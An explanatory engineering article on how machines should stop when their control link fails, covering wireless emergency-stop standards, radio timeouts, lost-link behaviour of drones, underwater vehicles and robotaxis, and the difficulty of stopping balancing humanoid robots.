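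The operator must also be able to silence the handset quickly, for example by removing its battery without a tool. Because silence stops the machine, this gives the operator a last resort if the stop button breaks.

The German testing body DGUV Test checks such equipment against the standard. Under its *Principles of testing and certification of wireless control equipment* (2020), a manufacturer whose equipment tolerates signal interruptions must specify the longest one allowed, and the testers measure the time from the interruption to the stop command. For cranes, the response must come within 550 ms of the shutdown command.

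### What the 2025 draft changes

The IEC circulated a draft second edition in November 2025, and voting closed on 20 February 2026. The European version is due in June 2027. The IEC still lists the 2017 edition, whose contents were to remain unchanged until its stability date of 2026.

The IEC draft *Safety of machinery* (2025) states the reliability requirement more precisely. A safety function must reach either SIL 1 with a hardware fault tolerance of 1, meaning that it survives any one hardware fault, or PL c with a category 3 architecture. The ban on single faults already implied most of this, but the explicit levels leave less to dispute with an assessor. Every handset that a person carries would need an emergency stop or a general safe stop. According to a note, a wireless emergency stop cannot be a machine's only emergency stop.

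The larger change concerns deliberate interference. The 2017 edition requires a key switch, access code or similar protection against unauthorised use only where the application calls for it. The draft makes such protection compulsory and adds a cybersecurity clause with graded levels of protection against jamming and "record and replay".

Jamming silences a continuous signal and causes a false stop, which is a nuisance and may be costly. A replay attack has the opposite effect. Someone records genuine "run" messages and sends them again later, which could keep the machine moving after the operator has pressed stop. A checksum does not prevent this because the recorded message already contains a correct one. The receiver has to reject old sequence numbers, and each message needs a cryptographic code so that the attacker cannot simply replace the old number with a new one.

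### The Athena rescue robot's remote stop

The parts for a remote stop that signals continuously can cost less than €90. *Athena* (Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) presents the design of a 50 kg tracked rescue robot from the Technical University of Darmstadt with such a stop. The handset has a twist-to-release button and sends its state by three radio methods at once. Bluetooth Low Energy and ESP-NOW, a protocol for direct links between small circuit boards, each carry about 20 messages a second. LoRa, a slow method designed for long range, carries about nine.

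If no message arrives by any of the three routes for 300 ms, the remote stop uses electronic switches to cut power to the motors. The receiver must hold one input of the robot's stop board at a high voltage to keep the motors on, so a dead receiver also stops the robot. The remote stop depends on a microcontroller on that board, but the buttons on the robot's arm are wired so that they can disable the power switches directly, without the microcontroller.

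Fabian and colleagues tested the remote stop in five scenarios, switching it 1,000 times in each. They ran the LoRa test at 12 m in line of sight, with the other two radios off.

| Scenario | Delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Line of sight, 12 m | 8 ± 3 ms | 29 ms |
| Behind a pillar, 3 m | 8 ± 5 ms | 113 ms |
| Through a closed glass door, 12 m | 8 ± 4 ms | 62 ms |
| Through a stone wall, 12 m | 33 ± 29 ms | 128 ms |
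| LoRa only, 12 m | 249 ± 4 ms | 268 ms |

These times run from cancelling the stop on the handset to the return of power at the stop board's output. Fabian and colleagues timed the release because the voltage falls slowly after a cut-off, which would have distorted the result. They reason that a stop message travels as fast as a release message. This is plausible, but they did not time the stop itself or the cut-off after 300 ms of silence.

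The paper describes the remote stop as reliable throughout. If all 1,000 switchings in a scenario succeeded, the true failure rate in that scenario is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to short distances in one building. The switching test did not come near the limits of the stated range, which is about 20 m with obstacles and more than 70 m without.

### Choosing the timeout

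A longer timeout reduces false stops but lets the machine travel further before stopping. At 1.5 m/s, Athena's top speed, a machine covers 0.45 m during a 300 ms timeout, before it begins to brake. If it then slows at 1 m/s², it needs another 1.13 m to stop. These distances are for the worst case, in which the link fails just as someone presses the button. If the link failed earlier, part of the timeout has already passed by then.

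The watchdog starts its 300 ms count only when the last "run" message arrives. If that message takes 249 ms, as the switchings over LoRa did, the power could stay on for about 550 ms after the button press, and the robot would travel 0.82 m in that time.

The frequency of false stops depends on how many consecutive lost messages trigger the watchdog. If each message is lost independently with probability p, the average number of messages until k losses in a row is (1 − pᵏ) / (pᵏ(1 − p)). With p = 1% and k = 3, this is about 1.01 million messages, or 28 hours at ten messages a second. With p = 5%, it is about 8,420 messages, so the machine makes a false stop about every 14 minutes on average.

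| Messages per second | Losses before stop | Timeout | Travel at 1.5 m/s | Mean time between false stops, 1% loss | Same, 5% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.3 s | 0.45 m | 28 hours | 14 minutes |
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 s | 0.75 m | 32 years | 94 hours |
| 20 | 6 | 0.3 s | 0.45 m | 1,600 years | 39 days |

In the last row, doubling the message rate nearly eliminates false stops without any extra travel. Most of that improvement disappears on a real radio link, because losses tend to come in bursts. A person steps between the handset and the robot, the robot drives behind a steel shelf, or its Wi-Fi radio switches from one access point to the next, and whatever blocked one message is probably still there 100 ms later.

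Suppose the average loss is still 1%, but after one lost message the next has a 50% chance of being lost too. Then 0.5% of messages start a new burst of losses, and a quarter of the bursts last for three messages or more. At ten messages a second, this causes a false stop every 80 seconds instead of every 28 hours. Sending 20 messages a second lengthens the interval only to about 97 seconds if the bursts last just as long in seconds.

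A longer timeout doesn't help such a link much either. With these bursts, tolerating one more lost message only halves the number of false stops, whereas with independent losses of 1% it would make them a hundred times rarer. Getting down to about one false stop a day would take a timeout of 1.3 seconds, far above the 0.5 seconds in IEC 62745, and the machine would travel almost 2 m in that time.

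An average loss rate is a poor basis for choosing a timeout because it doesn't show how long gaps in the signal last. The designer needs to record gap lengths where the machine will work, with the usual people, vehicles and radio traffic around it. If many gaps exceed the longest timeout the stopping distance allows, the designer has to improve the link.

A second radio path helps if it loses messages at different times from the first. Bluetooth and ESP-NOW both use the 2.4 GHz band, so one source of interference can block both, whereas LoRa normally uses much lower frequencies. But Athena's LoRa path is a weak backup. At nine messages a second, two lost messages in a row exceed the 300 ms timeout, which at 1% independent loss would cause a false stop about every 19 minutes. Extra paths do not weaken the stop, provided that a "stop" message on any path overrides "run" messages on the others.

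## Deciding what the machine does when it is cut off

The designer chooses in advance how the machine reacts when its watchdog timer expires, without knowing where the machine will be at that moment. A warehouse truck can brake almost anywhere, but a drone, a car in fast traffic or a walking robot may need a different reaction.

The table lists the usual reactions. The time limits are typical values, which designers adjust to the machine and its surroundings.

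| Reaction | Trigger and time limit | Relies on | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot halts | No valid message for 0.3 to 1 s | Brakes, a harmless place to stand | It blocks an exit or a crossing, or rolls down a slope |
| Drone hovers | No valid message for 0.5 s to a few seconds | A position fix, battery | It drifts, or the battery runs down |
| Drone returns | Link still down several seconds later | Satellite positioning, a clear path, battery | Someone jams the positioning signal, or the wind is too strong |
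| Drone lands where it is | No position fix, or too little battery to return | Clear ground below | Water, traffic or people are below |
| Drone ends its flight | It leaves its permitted area; at once | Empty ground, or a parachute | It falls on someone |
| Road vehicle pulls over | Lost link or internal fault; no common limit | Sensors, navigation, free space at the roadside | There is no free space, or the fault affects the navigation |
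| Road vehicle stops in lane | It cannot pull over; at once | Brakes, the attention of other drivers | Someone hits it, or it blocks an ambulance |
| Underwater vehicle surfaces | Mission overdue, or no acoustic message for minutes to hours | Buoyancy | Ice, nets or ships are above it |

### Wheeled robots and underwater vehicles

Halting suits most wheeled robots, but it depends on the brakes. An electric wheel usually turns freely without power, so a robot that cuts its motor power on a ramp needs a brake that electricity holds open and a spring closes when the power is lost.

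A halt can also strand the robot in the dead zone where it lost the signal. In October 2011 the Japanese rescue robot Quince lost its communication cable inside a reactor building at Fukushima, where radiation kept people from fetching it. A designer can avoid stranding the robot by having it retrace its recorded path until the signal returns or it reaches a distance limit. No one supervises the robot while it retraces its path, so it must detect people in its way. Under the EU Machinery Regulation, retracing is allowed only for machines that drive themselves, because remotely driven ones must stop.

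An underwater vehicle without a cable normally has no radio link. Its operator can send short messages by sound, which travels at about 1,500 m/s in water. A command to a vehicle 3 km away takes two seconds to arrive and the reply takes another two, so a half-second watchdog is useless. Designers instead set the vehicle to surface when its mission runs over time, its battery runs low, water leaks in, or no acoustic message arrives for a long period.

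Many autonomous underwater vehicles carry a weight that they drop in an emergency, so they float up even if the motors are dead. If an electromagnet holds the weight, a power failure also releases it. At the surface the vehicle can determine its position by satellite and transmit it by radio.

Surfacing doesn't work under ice. Operators permanently lost the British research vehicle Autosub2 beneath an Antarctic ice shelf in 2005. A vehicle that drops its weight there ends up pressed against the underside of the ice. It has to travel back to open water before it surfaces, which takes working navigation and enough battery.

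### What a drone's return depends on

*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari et al., 2026) describes how a drone that loses its command link may hover, return or land, depending on its autopilot's configuration. Many autopilots combine these reactions in stages. By default, the open-source autopilot PX4 treats the link to the pilot's handset as lost after half a second without a signal. The drone then hovers for five seconds, in case the signal comes back, before it starts its return. For the data link to a ground station, the default is ten seconds without a signal.

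In a typical return, the drone climbs to a preset height, flies straight to the point where it took off, and lands. If a crane on the way is taller than the preset height, the drone may hit it. If the pilot launched from a boat that has since moved, the drone may come down in the water.

The greatest weakness is satellite positioning. According to Sharifi and colleagues, most small drones rely on GPS alone to navigate the return. Civilian GPS signals have no encryption, so an attacker can imitate them and lead the drone off course. A jammer that floods a wide band with noise can also block the command link and the positioning signal together, leaving the drone without its means of getting home.

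A designer therefore needs another fallback that works without satellite positioning. A drone can use its motion sensors to stay level and a downward distance sensor to descend slowly, although it will drift with the wind. Its sensors may not distinguish grass from a road below. The drone cannot hover in place instead, because without a position fix it drifts until its battery is empty.

Ending the flight, by stopping the motors or opening a parachute, relies on the fewest parts. It makes sense when the drone is about to leave an area where a fall would be harmless. The Alauda Airspeeder needed to end its flight this way at Goodwood.

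### How wind sets the battery reserve

The flight home takes t = D / (v − w), where D is the distance, v the drone's speed through the air and w the headwind. A drone 2 km out that flies at 10 m/s needs 200 s in still air. Against a headwind of 5 m/s it moves over the ground at only 5 m/s, so it needs 400 s.

Suppose a full battery lasts 25 minutes, or 1,500 s, and the motors draw about the same power throughout. If the drone waits 10 s to register the lost link and then hovers for 5 s, it uses 15 s before it turns back. Climbing and landing take another 60 s. The operator also wants to land with 20% of the battery left, which is 300 s of flight.

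| Headwind | Flight home | Total with waiting, landing and 20% left | Share of a full battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 200 s | 575 s | 38% |
| 5 m/s | 400 s | 775 s | 52% |
| 8 m/s | 1,000 s | 1,375 s | 92% |
| 10 m/s | never arrives | – | – |

In a headwind of 5 m/s, the drone must therefore have at least 52% of its battery left when it loses the link. A fixed alarm that sends it home at 30% would be too late. The remaining charge would last 450 s, but the flight home, climb and landing take 460 s, so the motors would stop about ten seconds before touchdown.

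Pilots can easily misjudge how far a drone can go and still get back when it flies out with the wind behind it. With a 5 m/s tailwind, the drone covers the first 2 km in 133 s and uses only 9% of its battery, but the way back takes three times as long. It would have to turn round at 4.2 km, with 81% of the battery left, whereas in still air it could go 5.6 km. The wind may also be stronger at the height to which the drone climbs for its return.

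The autopilot should estimate the wind during the flight and keep recalculating the time needed to get home. If the link fails when the drone no longer has enough battery to return, the drone should land early, while it can still reach a landing site that the operator chose before take-off.

### Aviation rules on a lost command link

Aviation rules leave most of this choice to the manufacturer and the operator. EU Delegated Regulation 2019/945 sets product requirements for drones by class. Untethered drones in classes C1 to C3, which can weigh up to 25 kg, must have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost data link. If that fails, they must end the flight in a way that reduces the effect on people in the air and on the ground. The regulation sets no time limit and does not specify whether the drone hovers, returns or lands.

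In the United States, Part 107 of the aviation regulations covers small drones that the pilot keeps in sight. Before each flight, the pilot must check that the control links work and that the drone has enough power for the planned time. The pilot must also make sure that the drone would not unduly endanger anyone if control were lost for any reason. Part 107 does not require the drone to respond to a lost link in any specific way.

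The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a separate rule, Part 108, for flights beyond the pilot's sight, where nobody can watch what a cut-off drone does. It would regulate aircraft manufacturing, operations and separation from other aircraft, according to the FAA's *Beyond Visual Line of Sight (BVLOS)* (2025). Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final version was still under federal review on 3 December 2026. Until it takes effect, operators need individual permission for such flights.

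A larger unmanned aircraft that shares airspace with airliners can report a lost link by setting its transponder to code 7400. Air traffic controllers cannot steer it, but they can direct other aircraft away from it. Because they need to know where it will go, it must follow a route that its operator programmed in advance, even if it could compute a shorter one on the spot.

### Robotaxis that stopped in the road

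A robotaxi drives itself without a steady stream of commands, so its sensors and onboard computer can keep it in its lane during a short gap in the mobile network. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that when a car of the American operator Waymo cannot resolve a situation, it asks a remote team for advice, but the team does not take over the driving. The danger is that the car may need this advice and not receive it.

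SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, calls the intended end state a "minimal risk condition". A level 4 vehicle must reach it without human help, whereas a level 3 vehicle may rely on a person to take over. The typical example has always been a stop on the shoulder or elsewhere outside the traffic lanes, according to the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School.

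On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis of Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped where they were in the Chinese city of Wuhan, some of them in the fast lane with traffic passing on both sides (Tech Brew, 2026). A passenger named Lu told City News Service that he had spent nearly two hours in a car in the middle of the Third Ring Road while large trucks sped past (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*). His video showed that calls to the number on the rear-seat screen repeatedly ended automatically.

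Passengers could open the doors, but a police officer quoted by GDN Online said some hesitated to get out because of heavy traffic. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars, according to Wang in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*.

The cause is uncertain. Police spoke of a "system failure" and were still investigating when Reuters (2026) reported the incident. Apollo Go's customer service blamed network abnormalities, according to EVMagz, but Baidu had made no official statement on the cause. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suspected that either a fault in the connection to Baidu's servers or a flaw in the software triggered a "safe stop" in the cars. They added that the designers may not have allowed for so many cars stopping at once. Dozens of cars stopped on elevated roads can close part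 of a city, even though traffic can pass a single stopped car.

The power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 stranded Waymo robotaxis, although the company did not report a failed radio link. A substation fire left almost a third of the city without electricity and switched off its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm before they cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited in the road.

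Such a queue grows quickly. Suppose 20 people each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, hardly any car waits long. At 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the queue waits 15 minutes. The delay has the same effect on that car as a link loss, but a monitor that checks only the connection would not detect it because the radio still works.

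Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent software failure in Waymo's cars. His explanation is only partly convincing because, although Waymo had too few people answering the cars' requests, its engineers had also designed the cars to wait in traffic for a reply.

The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled. The Ukrainian outlet GSMinfo, summarising a Fast Company investigation, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer, so the authority's figure may be a count of stops that includes some cars more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, and one of them delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

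City officials had no direct way to move the cars. Emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the line, according to GSMinfo. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted the company's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. about a car that was keeping a fire truck from reaching a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026). More messages followed over the next three hours.

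Waymo eventually directed the whole fleet to pull over and park. This redirection worked because the mobile network was still running. If the power cut had also disabled the network, the cars would have needed the same instruction on board. For example, a car could pull over by itself after waiting 30 seconds for an answer. Waymo instead began giving its cars information about outages so that they make fewer requests when crossing dark intersections. This shortens the queue, but a car that needs an answer can still get stuck.

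Waiting also drains the battery. In July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026).

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has worked on the SAE definitions, argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the San Francisco stops show why the minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard that every such stop must meet. In his view, a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not should arguably count as level 3. With a minimum standard, an assessor could test where the car stops as well as whether it stops. The standard would have to allow for a car whose steering or sensors have failed, since such a car may be unable to leave its lane.

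### Carrying on without the operator

A machine can also finish its task after the link fails. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Prompt2Auto* with a robot arm that an operator steered from a console. The operator used the arm to draw a treble clef on a whiteboard, then began another beside it. The researchers cut the network partway through the second drawing, and the arm completed it by itself.

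The arm had learned the shape from the first drawing alone, using Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that makes predictions and estimates how uncertain each one is. The program describes each point of the curve by its distance and direction from the starting point. It predicts the next small movement from the last few points and the changes between them, adds that movement to the curve, and repeats. It also compares distances in the two drawings to adjust for their different sizes.

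This approach lets the robot continue its task when the connection drops. Yang and colleagues present the drawing as a simplified model of remote surgery, in which an instrument that freezes halfway through a stitch may do more harm than one that completes it. But they demonstrated only one network cut and gave no success rate. Drawing on a whiteboard also involves none of the resistance or bleeding that a surgeon would react to, and they acknowledge that the method has difficulty with tasks that involve a lot of contact.

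If the arm carries on autonomously after the link fails, the operator can no longer stop, steer or redirect it from the console, and the paper describes no other way to stop it. An operator who unplugs the console in alarm would start the autonomous motion instead of stopping the arm.

The arm's program also has to infer what the operator intended, and the operator may have been about to change course when the link failed. If the program has learned several shapes, it selects the one most similar to the unfinished movement, even if none fits well. Yang and colleagues suggest asking the operator for more input when the choice is ambiguous, but that is impossible once the link has failed.

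High uncertainty alone does not stop the motion either. Under their formula, the prediction ends only when the uncertainty exceeds a threshold and the predicted position is close to the end point of the original drawing. If the uncertainty rises halfway through, the program keeps predicting. They suggest limiting the arm's actions according to uncertainty in practical use. A designer should make that limit compulsory, cap the time and distance the arm may travel alone, and give someone beside the arm a stop button that works without the network.

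US military policy limits how a semi-autonomous weapon may continue its mission after losing communication. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that a human operator has selected. The original 2012 edition requires designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that, if communications degrade or fail, the weapon does not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

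The provision does not require the weapon to break off an attack on a target the operator has already chosen, nor does it specify whether the aircraft or vehicle carrying the weapon should return, wait or land. Under both the 2012 edition and the 2023 revision, a weapon system that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area must end it or obtain further input from the operator. Without a link, the system cannot obtain that input, so it must end the engagement.

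Under the same principle, a robot arm that loses its link could finish a movement if the operator had approved the full path, but not if the program had predicted it. The operator of the Prompt2Auto arm had drawn only the beginning of the second treble clef, so the arm would not be allowed to finish it.

### Questions that select a reaction

A designer needs to answer these questions for every place where the machine might lose its link:

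1. Is the machine safe if it halts right here? If so, it should halt, because any other reaction relies on more parts.
2. How long can it stay there? A drone can hover for minutes and a robotaxi can idle for hours, while a parked truck with its brakes on can stay for days.
3. If it has to move first, what does it need for that, and could the cause of the link loss disable this too? A drone that may meet a jammer needs a reaction that works without satellites.
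4. Can it detect people and obstacles on the way without outside help?
5. Does it have enough energy to finish the movement in the worst wind, current or traffic that the operator allows?
6. What happens if the whole fleet reacts in the same way at once?
7. Who can still stop it during the reaction, and by what means? If nobody can, the designer has to limit how far and how long it may continue.
8. What does it do if the chosen reaction turns out to be impossible? The last resort should rely on as few working parts as possible.
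9. What happens when the link returns? A halted machine must wait for a deliberate restart, whereas a drone on its way home should keep flying until the pilot deliberately takes over.

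## Stopping a robot that must keep its balance

Most machines can switch off once they have stopped somewhere harmless. A humanoid can't, because it stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its posture. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg). In the same article, Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warns that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you". A 90 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor can hit the ground with up to 800 joules of energy.

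A robot that stops balancing falls in about a second, or sooner if its knees fold. In the simplest model, a weight on top of a light pole, the speed of the fall depends on √(h/g), where h is the height of the weight and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With the weight at 0.7 m, this is 0.27 s, and a pole that starts with a lean of 2° reaches nearly 7° after half a second and about 40° after a second.

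An ordinary machine needs no energy or computation to stay safe once it has stopped, but a humanoid can stand still only while its battery, sensors and balancing software keep working. Ding and colleagues call this problem the fail-passive gap.

The stop categories don't fit well either. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their robot's halt to a category 1 stop, but the power stays on while the robot stands. That makes it a category 2 stop unless something later removes the power, and ISO 13850 does not accept category 2 for an emergency stop. A robot could meet that requirement by sitting down or lowering itself onto a support before it switches off, but its controller would have to keep working until it was down.

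Some makers also design how the robot falls. David Reger, founder of the German company Neura Robotics, told Mint that its 80 kg humanoid tries to regain its balance after a fault such as an unresponsive knee. If it can't, it collapses onto itself, which should reduce the risk to people nearby. Once a robot is on the floor, cutting the power is usually the best way to stop it. The humanoid in Beijing was already on its back, so a power cut would not have made it fall.

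### Twelve link failures in the Siemens cell

Ding and colleagues built a 3 m by 1.5 m cell for a humanoid robot at Siemens. The robot, a Unitree G1 about 1.3 m tall, carried a one-inch cube between two points along a conveyor. The conveyor closes off most of the cell, and a light curtain covers the open side.

The safety equipment outside the robot consists of certified products, including a controller that sends the stop message by radio using PROFIsafe, a protocol based on the black-channel principle. Ding and colleagues have not yet calculated a PFHD for their own equipment.

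A software version of an industrial controller receives the stop message and sends a halt command to the G1's walking software. This gives the safety equipment a standard interface to the robot. But the controller runs on the same ordinary Linux computer as the balancing software, so one crash could disable both the stop and the robot's balance.

Ding and colleagues broke the link in four ways, three times each. They switched off the wireless access point, disconnected an antenna, unplugged the wired connection behind the access point, and stopped the safety controller. In all twelve trials the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 s. Twelve trials are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show that a humanoid can automatically stop without falling over when it loses the link.

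All four faults were upstream of the robot's computer, so the trials do not show what happens when that computer freezes, a joint fails or the balancing software makes a mistake. The test plan also included button presses while the robot handled the cube and people crossing the light curtain while it walked. Ding and colleagues have published timings but left the false-stop rate and stopping distances to a follow-up study.

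### The time budget

The total stopping time runs from the moment a person breaks the light curtain to the moment the robot stands still.

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | Configuration |
| Safety controller completes its cycle | 15–40 ms | Measurement |
| Radio delivers the stop message | 30–39 ms, at most 192 ms | Measurement, watchdog limit |
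| Robot's computer receives the message | 5–20 ms | Robot's log |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 300–1,000 ms | Video |

Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 s. The longest times in the table add up to 1.12 s if the radio takes 39 ms, but a stop message can take longer because the watchdog acts only after 192 ms. Allowing 192 ms for the radio raises the total to 1.27 s. A designer should use this figure, since the paper gives the watchdog limit as the upper bound for the radio step.

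Even 1.27 s may be too low. After a link failure, only the watchdog, the robot's computer and the mechanical stop add delay. Their longest times total 1.21 s, but the slowest trial took 1.3 s. Ding and colleagues say the trials match the budget, and the difference may come from rounding or from how they defined a standstill. The 1,000 ms figure may also be only the longest stop they filmed, in which case a slower one could occur.

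The light curtain, safety controller and radio account for at most 253 ms of the 1.27 s. The other 80% depends on the robot's unrated computer and software, so faster safety equipment would hardly shorten the stop.

### How far away the light curtain has to be

The formula S = K × T + C converts the stopping time into a distance. At the standard walking speed of 1,600 mm/s, a person covers 2.04 m in 1.27 s. With the paper's shorter time, the distance would be about 25 cm less. If the light curtain detects objects 30 mm wide, C adds 128 mm, and S comes to 2.17 m.

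This assumes that the danger stays in one place, but the robot may be walking towards the person. At 0.5 m/s it could cover another 0.64 m in 1.27 s, which brings the total to 2.8 m. Ding and colleagues' formula for the robot's travel gives an even larger value because it multiplies the speed by the whole stopping time and then adds the braking distance. This counts the braking twice, which makes the estimate conservative. They restrict the robot's speed and the points it walks to but do not publish a final distance for the cell.

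The cell is small by comparison. If the open side is one of the 3 m sides, no point inside is more than 1.5 m from a light curtain on that side. If it is one of the 1.5 m sides, the robot could work only in the last 83 cm at the far end, or the last 20 cm if the calculation includes the robot's own approach. The light curtain would therefore have to stand well outside the cell. A full enclosure avoids the problem. Mint describes one at an auto-parts factory, where humanoids from the American company Agility work inside a Plexiglas cage.

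The calculation also assumes that the stop succeeds. If the G1 instead fell towards the light curtain, its head would land about 1.3 m from its feet.

### Why a stop in mid-step takes longer

A walking robot spends part of every step on one foot. If the stop command arrives while both feet are on the ground, the robot can slow down quickly because its feet form a broad base. With one foot in the air, it can't freeze immediately, because its momentum would tip it over the standing foot. The controller first has to put the other foot down in a suitable place.

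That place is the capture point, where the robot must step to come to rest. In the pole model it lies v × √(h/g) ahead of the centre of mass, where v is the walking speed. With the centre of mass at 0.7 m, this is 13 cm at 0.5 m/s and 27 cm at 1 m/s. If the standing foot reaches that far forward, the robot can stop on it. Otherwise it must take a step, and perhaps another to bring its feet together. If a step takes 0.4 s, each extra step adds 0.64 m to the distance S.

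An emergency can happen at any point in the robot's step, so the designer has to plan for the worst moment. Ding and colleagues do not report when in the step each link failure occurred, and their twelve trials could easily have missed the worst moment. A humanoid that brakes too hard falls over, so braking harder does not solve the problem.

### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

At some moments the robot may be unable to stop safely. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM, a method for training a program, called a monitor, to recognise such moments.

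Here, a state is the robot's posture and motion at one instant. V(x) is the probability that the fallback controller, if it takes over in state x, brings the robot to a stable stand on both feet within a time limit, without a fall, a forbidden collision or an overextended joint. State x is safely stoppable if V(x) ≥ α, where the designer chooses the threshold α. A better fallback controller would make more states stoppable.

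Calculating V exactly is impractical for a robot with 29 joints, and failed stops would damage the real machine. Sun and colleagues therefore simulated the stops. They recorded a G1 performing a task with a conveyor cart, in which it picked up an object, carried it away and put it down. An augmented-reality headset overlaid virtual surroundings on the real robot, so collisions happened only in the simulator. They then loaded recorded states into the simulator, triggered the fallback controller and labelled each state safe or unsafe according to the outcome.

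A neural network learned to predict these labels. Each simulated stop gives only a yes or no, but if stops from similar states succeed seven times out of ten, the network minimizes its error by outputting 0.7. Its output should therefore approximate V.

Most moments of an ordinary run are harmless, so the network learns little from them. PRISM starts with evenly spaced states from three runs. In each later round, it adds three runs and takes many more samples where the network's errors are largest, typically near the boundary between safe and unsafe states. After 54 runs, the network recognised 87.9% of unsafe states. Sampling the same number of runs evenly gave 89.2%, but PRISM used about 40% fewer simulated stops (7,339 instead of 12,564).

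The table compares results from several experiments, for which Sun and colleagues trained separate networks.

| Test | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, normal friction | 88.8% | 91.9% |
| Simulation, high friction | 74.7% | 91.5% |
| Simulation, strictest threshold | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| Five test runs of the real robot | 94.1% | 70.0% |

The real robot performed the five test runs, but the only labels the paper describes came from simulated stops. An "unsafe" state in the last row therefore means that a stop from that state failed in the simulator.

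About 35% of the states sampled evenly from real runs were unsafe, so pressing the stop button at a random moment would have led to a failed stop about one time in three, at least in the simulator. In most of the simulated failures, the robot's legs stood still but its upper body hit something, rather than the robot falling. This happened because the fallback controller moves the arms to a fixed posture without accounting for the robot's surroundings. Changing how it moves the arms might therefore improve safety more than predicting the collisions.

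If the monitor stopped the robot at every warning, the robot would hardly get any work done. Out of 1,000 states, 350 of them unsafe, the monitor would flag 329 of the unsafe states and miss 21. It would also flag 195 of the 650 safe states, so it would give a warning in more than half of the 1,000 states. Sun and colleagues have not yet connected the monitor to the robot's stop.

The high-friction test is more informative about balance. On a high-grip floor, the feet cannot slide a little as the robot brakes, so it tips over their edges. The test set contained about 510 more unsafe states than under normal friction, and the monitor missed about 490 more. If the monitor detected the original unsafe states as well as before, it missed nearly all of the new ones.

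### Whether 99% accuracy satisfies SIL 2

Sun and colleagues claim that recognising more than 99% of unsafe states meets the risk-reduction requirements of SIL 2. They report a recognition rate of 99.38% in their table and 99.73% in their text, but both figures come from simulation with the strictest threshold, at which the monitor also rejects 38% of safe states.

A miss rate of 0.62%, treated as a probability of failure on demand, is 6.2 × 10⁻³, which is within the SIL 2 range of 10⁻³ to 10⁻². The 5.9% miss rate on the real runs would reach only SIL 1, and the 25.3% miss rate under high friction would not reach any SIL.

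However, this measure is meant for rare demands, and a working humanoid can enter unsafe states every time it picks something up. The hourly measure fits better. Under it, SIL 2 requires fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Suppose someone stops the robot once every 100 hours at a random moment, 30% of states are unsafe, and the monitor misses 0.62% of those. The robot would then be stopped in a missed unsafe state 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, 19 times the limit. With the figures from the real runs, the rate would be about 200 times the limit.

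Even a high enough accuracy would not show that the monitor meets a SIL, because a SIL also covers hardware failures and the way engineers specified and checked the software. Neighbouring states from the same run are also almost identical, so thousands of them amount to far fewer independent tests. Ding and colleagues are more cautious in their later paper and do not count such a monitor towards a PFHD.

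Small changes to the threshold α also have a large effect on the monitor's accuracy. When Sun and colleagues raised α from 0.47 to 0.57, the share of safe states recognised rose from 62% to 99%, while the share of unsafe states recognised fell from 99% to 82%. In this experiment α seems to apply to a danger score, because a lower value makes the monitor stricter, the reverse of their definition. Many scores lie close to 0.5, so a slightly different floor or load could make a carefully chosen threshold perform badly.

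PRISM is more convincing as a design tool. Sun and colleagues suggest using the failed stops to improve the fallback controller, which would let the robot stop from more states. If a designer connects the monitor to the robot, the monitor may trigger a stop early, but it must not hold back a stop that a person has commanded.

### Standards for robots that balance

Existing safety standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks do not cover machines that fall over without power. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, ISO 3691-4 excludes such robots from its rules for driverless trucks, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482, which covers service robots, does not apply to industrial sites. A draft standard for industrial mobile robots, ISO 26058-1, also excludes robots that need power to stay upright.

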